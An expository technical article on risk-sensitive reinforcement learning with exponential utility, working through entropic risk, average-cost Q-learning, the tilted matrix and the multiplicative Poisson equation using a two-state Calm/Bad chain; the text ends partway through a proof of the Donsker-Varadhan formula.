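# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with exponential utility: why multiplicative costs need their own update rules

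## Background: additive costs and the learning rules built on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns how to act from the costs or rewards that follow its actions. Usually, the agent tries to keep its expected cost low, either in total or per step. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how much the cost varies around its expectation. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, give the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a road that is slower on average but very unlikely to bring a huge delay. Exponential utility is a long-established way to express this preference mathematically. The agent minimises the expected exponential of its total cost, which gives high-cost runs far more weight than low-cost ones.

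The standard learning rules assume that costs add up from step to step. They work because of a few properties of sums and expectations.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost c(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and a probability P(y | x, a) of moving to state y next. That probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. One of Prashanth and Fu's examples is a machine that wears out. The state is the machine's condition, a worn machine costs more to run, and each period the owner either keeps the machine or pays to replace it. Under a mild assumption about how machines deteriorate, the best policy is to replace the machine once its wear reaches a certain threshold.

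When the policy is fixed, we can omit the actions and describe the process as a Markov chain, with a cost c(x) for each state x and a transition matrix P whose row x lists the probabilities of the next state.

A chain with two states, Calm and Bad, is enough to show most of what matters. A step in Calm costs 0 and a step in Bad costs 1. At each step the chain stays in its current state with probability p and switches with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.5 (the "independent" chain), the next state is equally likely to be Calm or Bad, whatever the current state. With p = 0.9 (the "persistent" chain), a spell in either state lasts ten steps on average.

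### Discounted cost and average cost

A process that never stops can run up an infinite total cost, and there are two common ways round this. One is to discount: a cost m steps ahead counts for γᵐ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V(x) be the expected discounted total starting from x. Splitting off the first step gives

V = c + γPV,

or in words, the value of a state is its cost now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the two-state chain with γ = 0.9, the independent version has V(Calm) = 4.5 and V(Bad) = 5.5. In the persistent version the values are about 3.21 and 6.79, because a bad start now takes longer to wear off.

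The other way is to take the long-run average cost per step, g, which is the limit of the expected total over n steps divided by n. If the chain can get from every state to every other, g is the same wherever it starts. The starting point still matters for the total, though, and a second quantity v(x) keeps track of it: the expected sum of the differences between each step's cost and g. The two satisfy the additive Poisson equation,

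g + v = c + Pv,

where g is a single number added to every entry of v. The equation determines v only up to a constant. Each row of P sums to 1, so adding 10 to every entry of v adds 10 to both sides.

For the two-state chain, let v(Calm) = 0 and v(Bad) = d. The equation for Calm is then g = (1 − p)d, and the one for Bad is g + d = 1 + pd, or g = 1 − (1 − p)d. Adding them gives 2g = 1, so the average cost is 0.5 for both the independent chain and the persistent one. Persistence affects only d, which is 1 for the independent chain and 5 for the persistent one. Judged by average cost alone, the two chains are equally good, even though bad spells last five times as long in the persistent one.

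### Learning from single transitions

If the agent knew P and c, it could solve these equations directly or use value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know P or c and observes only the states it visits and the costs it incurs.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes do with that. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with what happened. A TD method compares each forecast with the next one: if Monday's forecast was 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, then forecasts for days like Monday should go up, and there is no need to wait. For discounted costs, the rule after a move from x to y is

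V(x) ← V(x) + η [c(x) + γV(y) − V(x)],

where η is a small step size. The agent pays c(x), looks up its current estimate for the new state, combines the two into a target, and moves its estimate for x a fraction η of the way there. Suppose both estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and the chain spends two steps in Bad and is still there afterwards. The first target is 1, which moves V(Bad) to 0.1. The second is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, which moves it to 0.199.

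TD learning evaluates a policy but does not choose one. For that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analyse a rule that keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action. Q(x, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a now and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

Q(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ Σ P(y | x, a) min Q(y, b),

with the sum over next states y and the minimum over next actions b. (Watkins and Dayan work with rewards, and so have a maximum.) The update copies the TD rule:

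Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [c(x, a) + γ min Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)].

The agent stores a value for each state-action pair so that it can update from a single transition. This works because the minimum over actions is inside the expectation in the equation for Q. In the corresponding equation for V, the minimum is taken over expectations, which the agent cannot compute from one outcome of one action.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They picture each observed transition as a card in a deck. The current Q-values are exactly optimal for an artificial process that replays cards from the deck, and this process approaches the real one as the deck grows. The argument relies on discounting to make whatever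 happens after enough steps negligible.

### Average cost and the reference state

Without a discount, each application of V ← c + PV in plain value iteration adds about g to every entry. On the persistent chain, 1,000 rounds starting from zero give 497.5 for Calm and 502.5 for Bad. The difference of 5 is correct, but both values keep growing, and a long enough run ends in overflow, as Wang and Delage (2025) point out in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs*.

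Relative value iteration fixes this by subtracting, in every round, the current value at some reference state x₀:

V(x) ← c(x) + Σ P(x, y)V(y) − V(x₀).

Subtracting the reference value loses no information, because v is determined only up to an additive constant. With Calm as the reference state, the values of Calm and the other state in the persistent chain are (0, 1), (0.1, 1.9), (0.18, 2.62), and converge to (0.5, 5.5). The difference between them tends to 5 and the value of Calm tends to the average cost, so the same iteration finds both the relative values and the average cost.

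The method requires the chain to be aperiodic, meaning that it must not cycle through its states with a fixed period. At p = 0 the two-state chain alternates between its states, and the computed gap between Bad and Calm jumps between 1 and 0 forever instead of settling at the correct value of 0.5. Moving each estimate only part of the way towards its new value makes the gap converge.

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001), in *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost*, turned relative value iteration into a learning rule and gave the first rigorous convergence proof for average-cost Q-learning. Their update is

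Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [c(x, a) + min Q(y, b) − f(Q) − Q(x, a)].

Here f(Q) is the reference value. It can be one entry of the table, the smallest entry for one state, or the mean of all entries. It must change smoothly enough (it must be Lipschitz), and adding a constant to every entry of Q must add the same constant to f(Q). Earlier authors had avoided basing learning on relative value iteration because it can fail when entries update at different times, but Abounadi and colleagues showed that shrinking step sizes avoid this problem.

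Their theorem assumes that every policy produces a chain with a single recurrent group of states. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relaxes this assumption by allowing bad policies to get stuck in separate parts of the state space, as long as some policy connects those parts. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) extends the analysis to problems where the time between decisions varies.

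TD learning for a fixed policy also has an average-cost version. It keeps a separate running average of the observed costs and subtracts that average in place of a reference value.

### Why small noisy steps converge

All these rules are cases of stochastic approximation, which solves an equation by taking small steps based on noisy measurements. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, looked for the level x at which an experiment's average response equals a target, when each trial gives only one random response. Their rule raises x after a response below the target and lowers it after one above, with a step on trial n that shrinks like 1/n. These steps sum to infinity, so the search can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, derived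 the convergence of Q-learning from general results of this kind, under weaker conditions than before.

The general update is θ ← θ + η [H(θ) + noise], and the aim is to find a θ with H(θ) = 0. When the steps are tiny, θ hardly changes over many updates, and the noise in those updates largely cancels. θ then approximately follows the differential equation dθ/dt = H(θ), with the step sizes acting as small increments of time. If every solution of this equation converges to the right answer, the estimates do too, provided they stay bounded. For TD learning on the persistent chain with γ = 0.9, the gap D between the two values follows dD/dt = 1 − 0.28D if both entries update at the same pace. The gap therefore grows when it is below the correct difference, 3.57, and shrinks when it is above.

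For this to work, the noise must average to zero. With additive costs it does, because the expectation enters the equation linearly, so the target from one observed transition is an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. For example, when the persistent chain is in Bad and the discounted values are already correct, the target is 7.11 if the chain stays (probability 0.9) and 3.89 if it leaves (probability 0.1). The probability-weighted mean of these targets is 6.79, which is the right-hand side. If the equation instead contained the logarithm of an expectation, replacing the expectation with a single sample would give a target that is wrong on average, and smaller steps would not correct the error. Wang and Delage have this problem with more general measures of risk, and their Q-learning proof requires them first to construct an unbiased estimator with a special sampling scheme (multi-level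 Monte Carlo).

The noise must also not be too large. Robbins and Monro assumed bounded responses, and wrote that they did not know whether bounded variance would be enough. Neither condition suits reinforcement learning very well, because the target contains the estimates and can be as large as they are. Abounadi and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the variance of the noise is at most a constant times 1 + ‖Q‖², where ‖Q‖ measures the size of the current table. Additive rules satisfy this easily. In the two-state chain, the TD target is random only in which of two estimates it contains, so the noise cannot exceed the gap between them.

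For discounted costs, the differential equation leads to the right solution because c + γPV is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10, then after one application with γ = 0.9 they differ by at most 9. Exactly one set of estimates therefore satisfies V = c + γPV, and the differential equation moves all others towards it. The iterates stay bounded for much the same reason. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that they do so if a related differential equation is stable at the origin. That equation describes what happens when the estimates are enormous. The costs are then negligible, which leaves only the term γPV − V, and this pulls the estimates towards zero. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the same method for average rewards, where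 the equation for enormous estimates is the original one with every reward set to zero.

The average-cost map c + Pv never increases the distance between two sets of estimates, but it is not a contraction, because two sets that differ by 10 in every entry still differ by 10 after the map is applied. Abounadi and colleagues instead use the freedom to add a constant to the estimates. They first consider an idealised differential equation that subtracts the true average cost g in place of f(Q). Each path of this equation converges to a solution of the average-cost equation that depends on the starting point. The path of the actual equation from the same starting point differs from the idealised path y by a number r(t), the same in every entry. Since dr/dt = −r + g − f(y) and y converges, r converges too. The actual path therefore converges to the one solution for which f(Q) = g. Every stage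 of the argument uses the fact that adding a constant to every estimate adds the same constant to the output of the map.

The exponential criterion scores a policy by the growth rate of the expected exponential of its total cost. Each step contributes a factor exp(α × cost), where α sets the aversion to risk, whereas under the average criterion each step adds a term. In the equation that replaces the Poisson equation, an unknown number multiplies the value function, and relative value iteration has to divide by a reference value instead of subtracting it. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation* (Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar, 2025) uses this equation alongside the additive one.

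## The exponential criterion of 1972 and how it weighs every moment

In 1972, Ronald Howard of Stanford University and James Matheson of the Stanford Research Institute introduced the exponential criterion to the theory of Markov decision processes in their paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Until then, the theory did not account for a decision maker's attitude to risk. Howard and Matheson reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), along with essays in which Howard explains where the exponential comes from.

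### From a sure amount to an exponential

Howard and Matheson define the certain equivalent of an uncertain reward as the sure amount that a person would find just as good. If a person values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, and both prizes go up by $100, it seems reasonable for them to value the new lottery at $125. Howard and Matheson assume that adding any amount Δ to every outcome adds Δ to the certain equivalent. They call this the delta property.

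The delta property leaves little choice of utility function. It requires E[u(X + Δ)] = u(c + Δ) for every Δ, where u is the utility function and c is the certain equivalent of an uncertain amount X. Howard differentiates this equation once and then twice with respect to Δ, sets Δ to zero and divides the second result by the first. Since different lotteries can have the same c, the ratio u″/u′ must be constant. If the constant is zero, u is linear and only the mean matters; otherwise u is exponential.

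The usual measure of risk aversion is −u″/u′, so the delta property amounts to constant risk aversion, an equivalence that *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (2013) states as a theorem. Constant risk aversion is not very realistic, because a gamble over $1,000 usually worries a poor person more than a rich one. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) gives this as the main reason people often consider exponential utility unrealistic. Howard and Matheson conceded that few decision makers would accept the delta property in all circumstances, but thought it "a very useful approximation in practical problems". It is especially useful in a Markov decision process, because by the time the agent chooses its next action, all past costs are a sure amount, which an agent with the delta property can ignore.

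Howard and Matheson maximise reward, with utility −exp(−γ × reward) for a risk-averse agent with coefficient γ. If we count costs as negative rewards and write α for γ, the agent minimises E[exp(αX)], where X is now the total cost. The certain equivalent becomes a sure cost, which most authors now call the entropic risk:

entropic risk of X = (1/α) ln E[exp(αX)].

For a process that never stops, the exponential criterion is the entropic risk per step in the long run,

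J = (1/α) × the limit of (1/n) ln E[exp(α × total cost over n steps)],

which Howard and Matheson computed from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

When the two-state chain starts in Calm or Bad with equal probability and runs for ten steps, the expected total cost is 5 for both the independent and the persistent version. With α = ln 2, each unit of cost doubles the weight of a run, and the entropic risk is 5.85 for the independent chain and 8.05 for the persistent one. Entropic risks of independent costs add up, so 5.85 is ten times the one-step figure, log₂ 1.5 = 0.585. The persistent chain has a higher risk because its bad steps come together, and runs with long bad spells contribute most of the expected weight.

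### Consistency over time

A more obvious way to account for risk is to minimise the mean cost plus α/2 times the variance, as in Markowitz's theory of investment. Over several steps, however, this criterion can favour a plan that the agent will later want to abandon. Suppose that a fair coin toss leads to a cost of 4 on heads, and to a choice between costs of 0 and 1 on tails. Once tails has come up, the agent will choose 0. Before the toss, with α = 1, planning to choose 0 gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, for a score of 4. Planning to choose 1 gives a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25, for a score of 3.625. The criterion therefore favours adding an unnecessary cost after tails, because this brings the good outcome closer to the bad one. Entropic risk is 3.325 for choosing 0 and 3.355 for choosing 1, so the plan and the later choice agree.

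*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a survey by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), helps explain the problem. With α = 1, the mean-variance score corresponds to an increasing utility function only if no reward exceeds its mean by more than 1. In the coin example, paying 0 leaves the agent 2 better off than the mean, which exceeds this limit, so a further saving there makes the score worse. *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* (Biswas and Borkar, 2023) lists the lack of time consistency among the problems with mean-variance criteria that made the exponential attractive.

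The exponential is consistent over time because exp(α(X + Y)) = exp(αX) × exp(αY). If X is the cost so far and Y the cost to come, the agent can average over Y first, replace Y by its entropic risk given what has happened, and then average over X. This is the tower property, and *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) uses it to derive Bellman equations much like the risk-neutral ones. If Vₙ(x) is the entropic risk of the next n steps from state x, then

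Vₙ₊₁(x) = c(x) + (1/α) ln Σ P(x, y) exp(αVₙ(y)),

and with several actions the agent takes the minimum of the right-hand side over them. Writing h for exp(αV) removes the logarithm:

hₙ₊₁(x) = exp(αc(x)) Σ P(x, y) hₙ(y).

Few other criteria are consistent in this way. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome, never fall when every outcome gets worse, and rise by Δ when every outcome gets worse by Δ. They prove that if such a measure is also consistent over time and gives some weight to every possible loss, it must be the entropic risk for some value of α, with the mean and the worst case as special cases. For convex risk measures, *Spatial Risk Measures* shows that consistency at one intermediate stage is enough to give the same result, under mild conditions.

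Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, get a similar result by asking which criteria dynamic programming can optimise. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, any continuous criterion that Bellman updates can optimise exactly must rank policies the same way as either the mean or an exponential utility. Storing the whole distribution of future rewards, as distributional reinforcement learning does, doesn't let Bellman updates optimise any others exactly.

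Dynamic programming also works for other utilities and for conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, if the agent includes the cost so far in the state. But the state then has a continuous component, which requires much more computation. So the case for exponential utility is partly convenience, because it lets the agent keep the original states.

### What "all moments" means

Expanding the exponential gives

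E[exp(αX)] = 1 + αE[X] + (α²/2) E[X²] + (α³/6) E[X³] + …

This is why Biswas and Borkar, among others, describe the criterion as a weighted sum of all moments. If costs are nonnegative and α is positive, no term in the series is negative, so every moment counts against the policy.

However, these raw moments overlap. E[X³] can be large just because the mean is large. The logarithm separates the effects, and the coefficients become cumulants:

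(1/α) ln E[exp(αX)] = mean + (α/2) × variance + (α²/6) × κ₃ + (α³/24) × κ₄ + …

The third cumulant, κ₃, is the expected cube of the deviation from the mean. It is positive if the long tail is toward high costs and negative if it is toward low costs. The fourth, κ₄, is the expected fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. Howard derived this series in another paper that Howard and Matheson reprint. He pointed out that the series stops after the variance for a normal distribution, so the mean-variance approximation is exact in that case.

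For other distributions it can be quite inaccurate. Cost A is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Cost B is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. Cost C, the mirror image of B, is 1.5 with probability 0.8 and −1 (a gain) with probability 0.2. With α = 1, they compare as follows.

| Cost | Mean | Variance | κ₃ | Mean + ½ variance | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.434 |
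| B | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.674 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.297 |

The exponential criterion gives A a value of ln((1 + e²)/2) = ln 4.195 ≈ 1.434 and B a value of ln(0.8e^0.5 + 0.2e³) = ln 5.336 ≈ 1.674. The mean-variance criterion ranks all three equally, but an agent with exponential utility would accept 0.24 of extra cost to exchange B for A. Most of that difference comes from κ₃, which adds 0.25 to B's value. A's value is below 1.5 mainly because its fourth cumulant is −2, which subtracts 0.083.

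The phrase "penalises all moments" is correct for the raw moments of nonnegative costs, but not for the cumulants. Adding 1 to every outcome makes all the costs nonnegative. The third raw moments are then 14 for A, 15.5 for B and 12.5 for C, and all of them raise E[exp(αX)]. The third cumulants are unchanged, and C's still lowers its entropic risk. An agent with exponential utility is averse to variance but not to irregularity in itself, and it favours a small chance of an unusually low cost.

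The cumulant series also converges only over a limited range of α. For A, it diverges once α exceeds π/2, although the entropic risk is well defined for any α. Mean-variance is therefore best seen as an approximation for small α, and how small α must be depends on how widely the costs vary.

### Entropic risk as a worst case with a charge

Entropic risk can also be written without any exponential. Let P be the distribution that the agent believes in and Q any alternative. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is the expected value, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is zero if the two agree and grows as they move apart. For α > 0,

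(1/α) ln E[exp(αX)] = the maximum over Q of { expected cost under Q − (1/α) D(Q‖P) }.

We can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to maximize the expected cost minus a penalty for departing from P. A larger α lowers this penalty. The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(α × cost) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. For cost B with α = 1, this raises the probability of a cost of 3 from 0.2 to 0.753. The expected cost rises to 2.382, and subtracting the penalty of 0.708 gives the 1.674 in the table.

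The formula connects exponential utility with robust control, the design of policies that still work when the model is wrong. Biswas and Borkar trace this connection to work on games in which one player controls the system and the other supplies the disturbances.

The guarantee follows from rearranging the formula. Under any alternative Q, the expected cost is at most the entropic risk plus D(Q‖P)/α. If the chance of paying 3 in cost B is really 0.3 instead of 0.2, the relative entropy is 0.028, so the expected cost is at most 1.703, and its actual value is 1.25. A policy with low entropic risk therefore has a reasonable expected cost under every model close to the assumed one. The entropic risk also gives a bound on the tail. If the model is right, the chance that the cost exceeds the entropic risk by t or more is at most exp(−αt).

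But the entropic risk alone does not bound the expected cost under a wrong model. The opponent's choice for B has an expected cost of 2.382, well above the entropic risk of 1.674. The entropic risk also ignores outcomes that the model leaves out. If P gives an event zero probability, any Q that allows the event has infinite relative entropy, so the opponent never chooses such a Q, however large α is. If B could really cost 50 but P ruled that out, the entropic risk would not reflect it for any α. Finally, the relative entropy penalty does not distinguish probabilities the designer has measured carefully from guesses.

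By the chain rule, the relative entropy between two distributions over whole paths is the sum of the expected relative entropies of their steps, so a model that is slightly wrong at every step is very far from the truth after a million steps. For long runs, the guarantee therefore bounds the average cost per step, which under the other model is at most J plus 1/α times the relative entropy per step. The chain rule is the counterpart of the tower property, and *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (2015) finds that relative entropy is essentially the only divergence that obeys the chain rule.

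### The size and sign of α

The entropic risk tends to the mean cost as α tends to 0. It rises with α and tends to the worst possible cost as α tends to infinity, even if that cost is very unlikely. For large α it is roughly the worst cost minus ln(1/p)/α, where p is the probability of the worst cost. With α = 10, B has an entropic risk of 2.84, close to its worst cost of 3.

These limits depend on the logarithm and the factor 1/α. Some papers minimise E[exp(αX)] directly, which gives the same ranking of policies for any fixed α > 0. But Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that this expectation tends to a constant as α goes to 0, so setting α to 0 does not give the risk-neutral problem.

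The size of α is meaningful only relative to the units of cost. An agent that switches from dollars to cents has to divide α by 100 to keep the same preferences. Doubling all the outcomes of B while leaving α at 1 more than doubles the entropic risk, from 1.674 to 4.417. *Utility-based acceptability indices* (2023) notes that only linear utility gives a certain equivalent that scales with the outcomes.

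The example in the 1972 paper shows how extreme α = 1 can be. A taxi driver works in three towns and chooses in each whether to cruise, go to a taxi stand or, in two of them, wait for a radio call. Going to the stand in every town earns the most on average, about 13.3 per trip. With α = 1, Howard and Matheson find that this policy has a certain equivalent of only 4.07 per trip, while the best policy, cruising everywhere, has a certain equivalent of 8.48. The first figure is so low because of a very unlikely run of trips. A driver at the stand in the third town has a one-in-eight chance of a trip that pays 2 and ends in the same town. The probability of n such trips in a row is (1/8)ⁿ, and their weight is exp(−2n). These runs alone limit the certain equivalent to at most 2 + ln 8 ≈ 4.08 per trip in the long run. Going to the stand everywhere is optimal only until α reaches 0.1.

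The sign of α causes confusion because some authors work with costs and others with rewards. If R = −X is the reward, then minimising the entropic risk of X is the same as maximising −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αR)], which has two extra minus signs. Merely replacing costs with rewards and "minimise" with "maximise" omits these minus signs and produces a risk-seeking agent. If the amounts in B are rewards and α = 1, a risk-averse agent values B at 0.703 and prefers a sure reward of 1. An agent that maximises ln E[exp(R)] values B at 1.674 and takes the gamble. Specialists also make sign errors. Zhang and colleagues minimise the expected exponential of cost but describe positive parameters as risk-seeking, when they are risk-averse.

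Costs and rewards differ in another way, even when all the signs are correct. For nonnegative rewards, exp(−αR) lies between 0 and 1, so a risk-averse agent's expected utility is always finite, as *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) notes. For nonnegative costs, exp(αX) has no upper limit. A spell in the Bad state of the persistent chain has an expected cost of 10. With α = ln 2, however, each additional step multiplies the probability of the spell by 0.9 and its weight by 2, so the terms of the expectation grow by a factor of 1.8 and the entropic risk is infinite. It is finite only if α is below about 0.105. If each step gave a reward of 1 instead of a cost of 1, a risk-averse agent with α = ln 2 would value the whole spell at log₂ 11, or about 3.46. J avoids this problem in the two-state chain because n steps cannot cost more than n.

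## The long-run cost as an eigenvalue, 1972 to 2017

J is defined by a limit over ever longer runs. When the chain has finitely many states, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* replaces this limit with an eigenvalue. In the long run, each extra step multiplies the expected exponential of the total cost by the same factor, which is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from P, c and α.

### The tilted matrix

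Fix a policy, so that each state x has a cost c(x) and a row of transition probabilities. Let hₙ(x) be the expected value of exp(α × total cost over n steps) when the chain starts in x. We have already seen that hₙ₊₁(x) = exp(αc(x)) Σ P(x, y) hₙ(y). The factor in front depends only on x, so it can go into the matrix:

M(x, y) = exp(αc(x)) P(x, y).

This is the tilted matrix. The recursion becomes hₙ₊₁ = Mhₙ, and since h₀ is 1 in every state, hₙ is Mⁿ applied to the all-ones vector.

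With α = ln 2, tilting doubles the row for Bad and leaves the row for Calm alone. The independent chain gets the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the persistent chain gets (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.8). These are no longer probabilities, and the 1.8 is what drives everything that follows. Repeated multiplication for the persistent chain gives:

| Steps | hₙ(Calm) | hₙ(Bad) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
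| 2 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 7.06 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 12.98 | 6.70 |
| 10 | 52.2 | 478.5 | 9.17 |
| 20 | 20,899 | 192,626 | 9.217 |

After a while both entries grow by a factor of about 1.82 per step, and the ratio between them stops changing.

### The Perron-Frobenius theorem

The theorem behind this pattern is due to Oskar Perron (1907) and Georg Frobenius (1912). It applies to square matrices that have no negative entries and are irreducible, which means that positive entries lead from every state to every other, possibly in several steps. Such a matrix has a positive eigenvalue λ that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value. The eigenvector h of λ is unique up to a scale factor and has only positive entries, and no other eigenvalue has a positive eigenvector. If the matrix is also aperiodic, all other eigenvalues are strictly smaller than λ in absolute value.

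Since exp(αc(x)) is never zero, M has zeros exactly where P does, so M is irreducible if the chain is.

The step from the theorem to J is short. The all-ones vector lies between h/max h and h/min h in every entry. Each multiplication by M preserves these inequalities, because M has no negative entries, and multiplies h by λ. Hence

λⁿ h(x)/max h ≤ hₙ(x) ≤ λⁿ h(x)/min h.

Take logarithms, divide by αn and let n grow. The terms with h vanish, which leaves

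J = (ln λ)/α

for every starting state. The inequalities also limit the error after n steps to (1/αn) ln(max h/min h), or about 3.2/n for the persistent chain. Over ten steps the entropic risk per step is 0.57 from Calm and 0.89 from Bad; over a hundred steps it is 0.836 and 0.868.

This argument also holds for periodic chains. At p = 0, where the two-state chain alternates, λ is √2 and J is exactly 0.5, since a run's total cost is hardly random. But the ratio hₙ(Bad)/hₙ(Calm) keeps jumping between 2 and 1 instead of converging to the correct value of √2. Additive value iteration had the same problem with this chain.

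### The multiplicative Poisson equation

The eigenvalue equation λh = Mh, written out, is

λh(x) = exp(αc(x)) Σ P(x, y) h(y).

In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022), Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues call this the multiplicative Poisson equation and call h the relative value function. They omit the factor 1/α, so their cost is αJ. The equation determines h only up to a constant factor, whereas the additive equation determines v up to an additive constant.

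For the two-state chain we need only solve a quadratic. The independent chain has λ = 1.5, so J = log₂ 1.5 = 0.585, and h(Bad) is twice h(Calm). For the persistent chain

λ = (2.7 + √0.89)/2 = 1.8217,

so J = 0.865. The row for Calm gives 0.9h(Calm) + 0.1h(Bad) = 1.8217h(Calm), and so h(Bad)/h(Calm) = 9.217. The average cost was 0.5 for both chains and could not tell them apart.

For a reference state x₀, h(x)/h(x₀) is the expected exponential of the sum of αc − ln λ over the steps from x until the chain first reaches x₀. Each step in Bad contributes a factor of 2/1.8217 = 1.098, and a spell in Bad lasts k steps with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, so summing over k gives the ratio 9.217. The additive counterpart is the expected sum of c − g over the same trip, which is an average of ten steps at 0.5 each, or 5.

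A similar pair of statements determines g and λ. The average cost g is the only number for which the expected sum of c − g over a round trip from x₀ is 0. Balaji and Meyn (2000) show in *Multiplicative ergodicity and large deviations for an irreducible Markov chain* that ln λ is the only number for which the expected exponential of the sum of αc − ln λ over a round trip is 1.

To connect the two equations, write h = exp(αv) and λ = exp(αJ) and take logarithms:

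J + v(x) = c(x) + (1/α) ln Σ P(x, y) exp(αv(y)).

The last term is the entropic risk of the next state's value. As α tends to 0, this term tends to the mean, Σ P(x, y) v(y), and the equation becomes the additive Poisson equation, g + v = c + Pv. *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) compares the two equations and proves that, for finite chains that mix well, J is an analytic function of α, including at α = 0. J therefore has a power series around α = 0, which begins with the average cost plus α/2 times the long-run variance. The long-run variance is the variance of the total cost over n steps divided by n, for large n.

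That variance is 0.25 for the independent chain. For the persistent chain it is 2.25, because costs k steps apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. At α = ln 2 the approximation gives 0.587 for the independent chain, which is very accurate. For the persistent chain it gives 1.280, which is impossible because no step can cost more than 1. The next table shows where the approximation fails for the persistent chain.

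| α | J | Mean + (α/2) × variance | v(Bad) − v(Calm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 4.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.613 | 4.86 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.865 | 1.280 | 3.20 |

The last column shows that starting in Calm instead of Bad is worth less to a more risk-averse agent, which may look odd. The effect arises because high-cost runs dominate the agent's expectation, and even those that start in Calm soon move to Bad. To see how soon, we need to know what the high-cost runs look like.

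### The twisted kernel

Divide each entry of the tilted matrix by λ and correct for the relative values at both ends of the transition:

P̃(x, y) = M(x, y) h(y) / (λh(x)).

Because λh = Mh, each row of P̃ sums to 1, so P̃, called the twisted kernel, is the transition matrix of a new Markov chain on the same states. The probability of an n-step path under P̃ is its original probability times exp(α × cost), times h(end)/(λⁿh(start)), because the values of h between the two ends cancel. P̃ therefore weights paths much as the exponential criterion does. It is the long-run version of the opponent's choice in the worst-case formula for entropic risk.

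Under P̃, the independent chain moves to Bad with probability 2/3 from either state. The persistent chain now moves from Calm to Bad with probability 0.506 instead of 0.1, and from Bad to Calm with probability 0.012 instead of 0.1. Its spells in Calm last two steps on average and its spells in Bad last 84, so the twisted chain spends 97.7% of its time in Bad.

This percentage is also the derivative of ln λ with respect to α, since Balaji and Meyn prove that this derivative equals the average cost under the twisted kernel. They also prove that the second derivative equals the long-run variance under that kernel. For the persistent chain, the first derivative is 0.5 at α = 0, 0.705 at α = 0.1, and 0.977 at α = ln 2. Since ln λ = αJ, J is the mean of the first derivative over the interval from 0 to α, which is why its value at α = ln 2, 0.865, lies between 0.5 and 0.977.

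Such runs are rare in simulations of the real chain, which makes J hard to estimate from samples. The twisted kernel also appears in the policy gradient formula, where the averages are over P̃ rather than P.

### Cost gained less relative entropy paid

In 1975 Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published a formula for the largest eigenvalue that involves no eigenvectors. For a Markov chain and α > 0 it is

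J = the maximum over Q of { average cost under Q − (1/α) × relative entropy of Q from P, per step }.

Q is any transition matrix on the same states that has a stationary distribution. The relative entropy per step is the average of D(Q(x, ·)‖P(x, ·)) over that distribution. The opponent from the previous section now chooses transition probabilities and incurs a penalty at every step for departing from the true ones.

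One half of the proof is Jensen's inequality. We can compute the expected exponential under Q instead of P if we divide by the likelihood ratio:

E under P of exp(α × cost) = E under Q of exp(α × cost − log-likelihood ratio).

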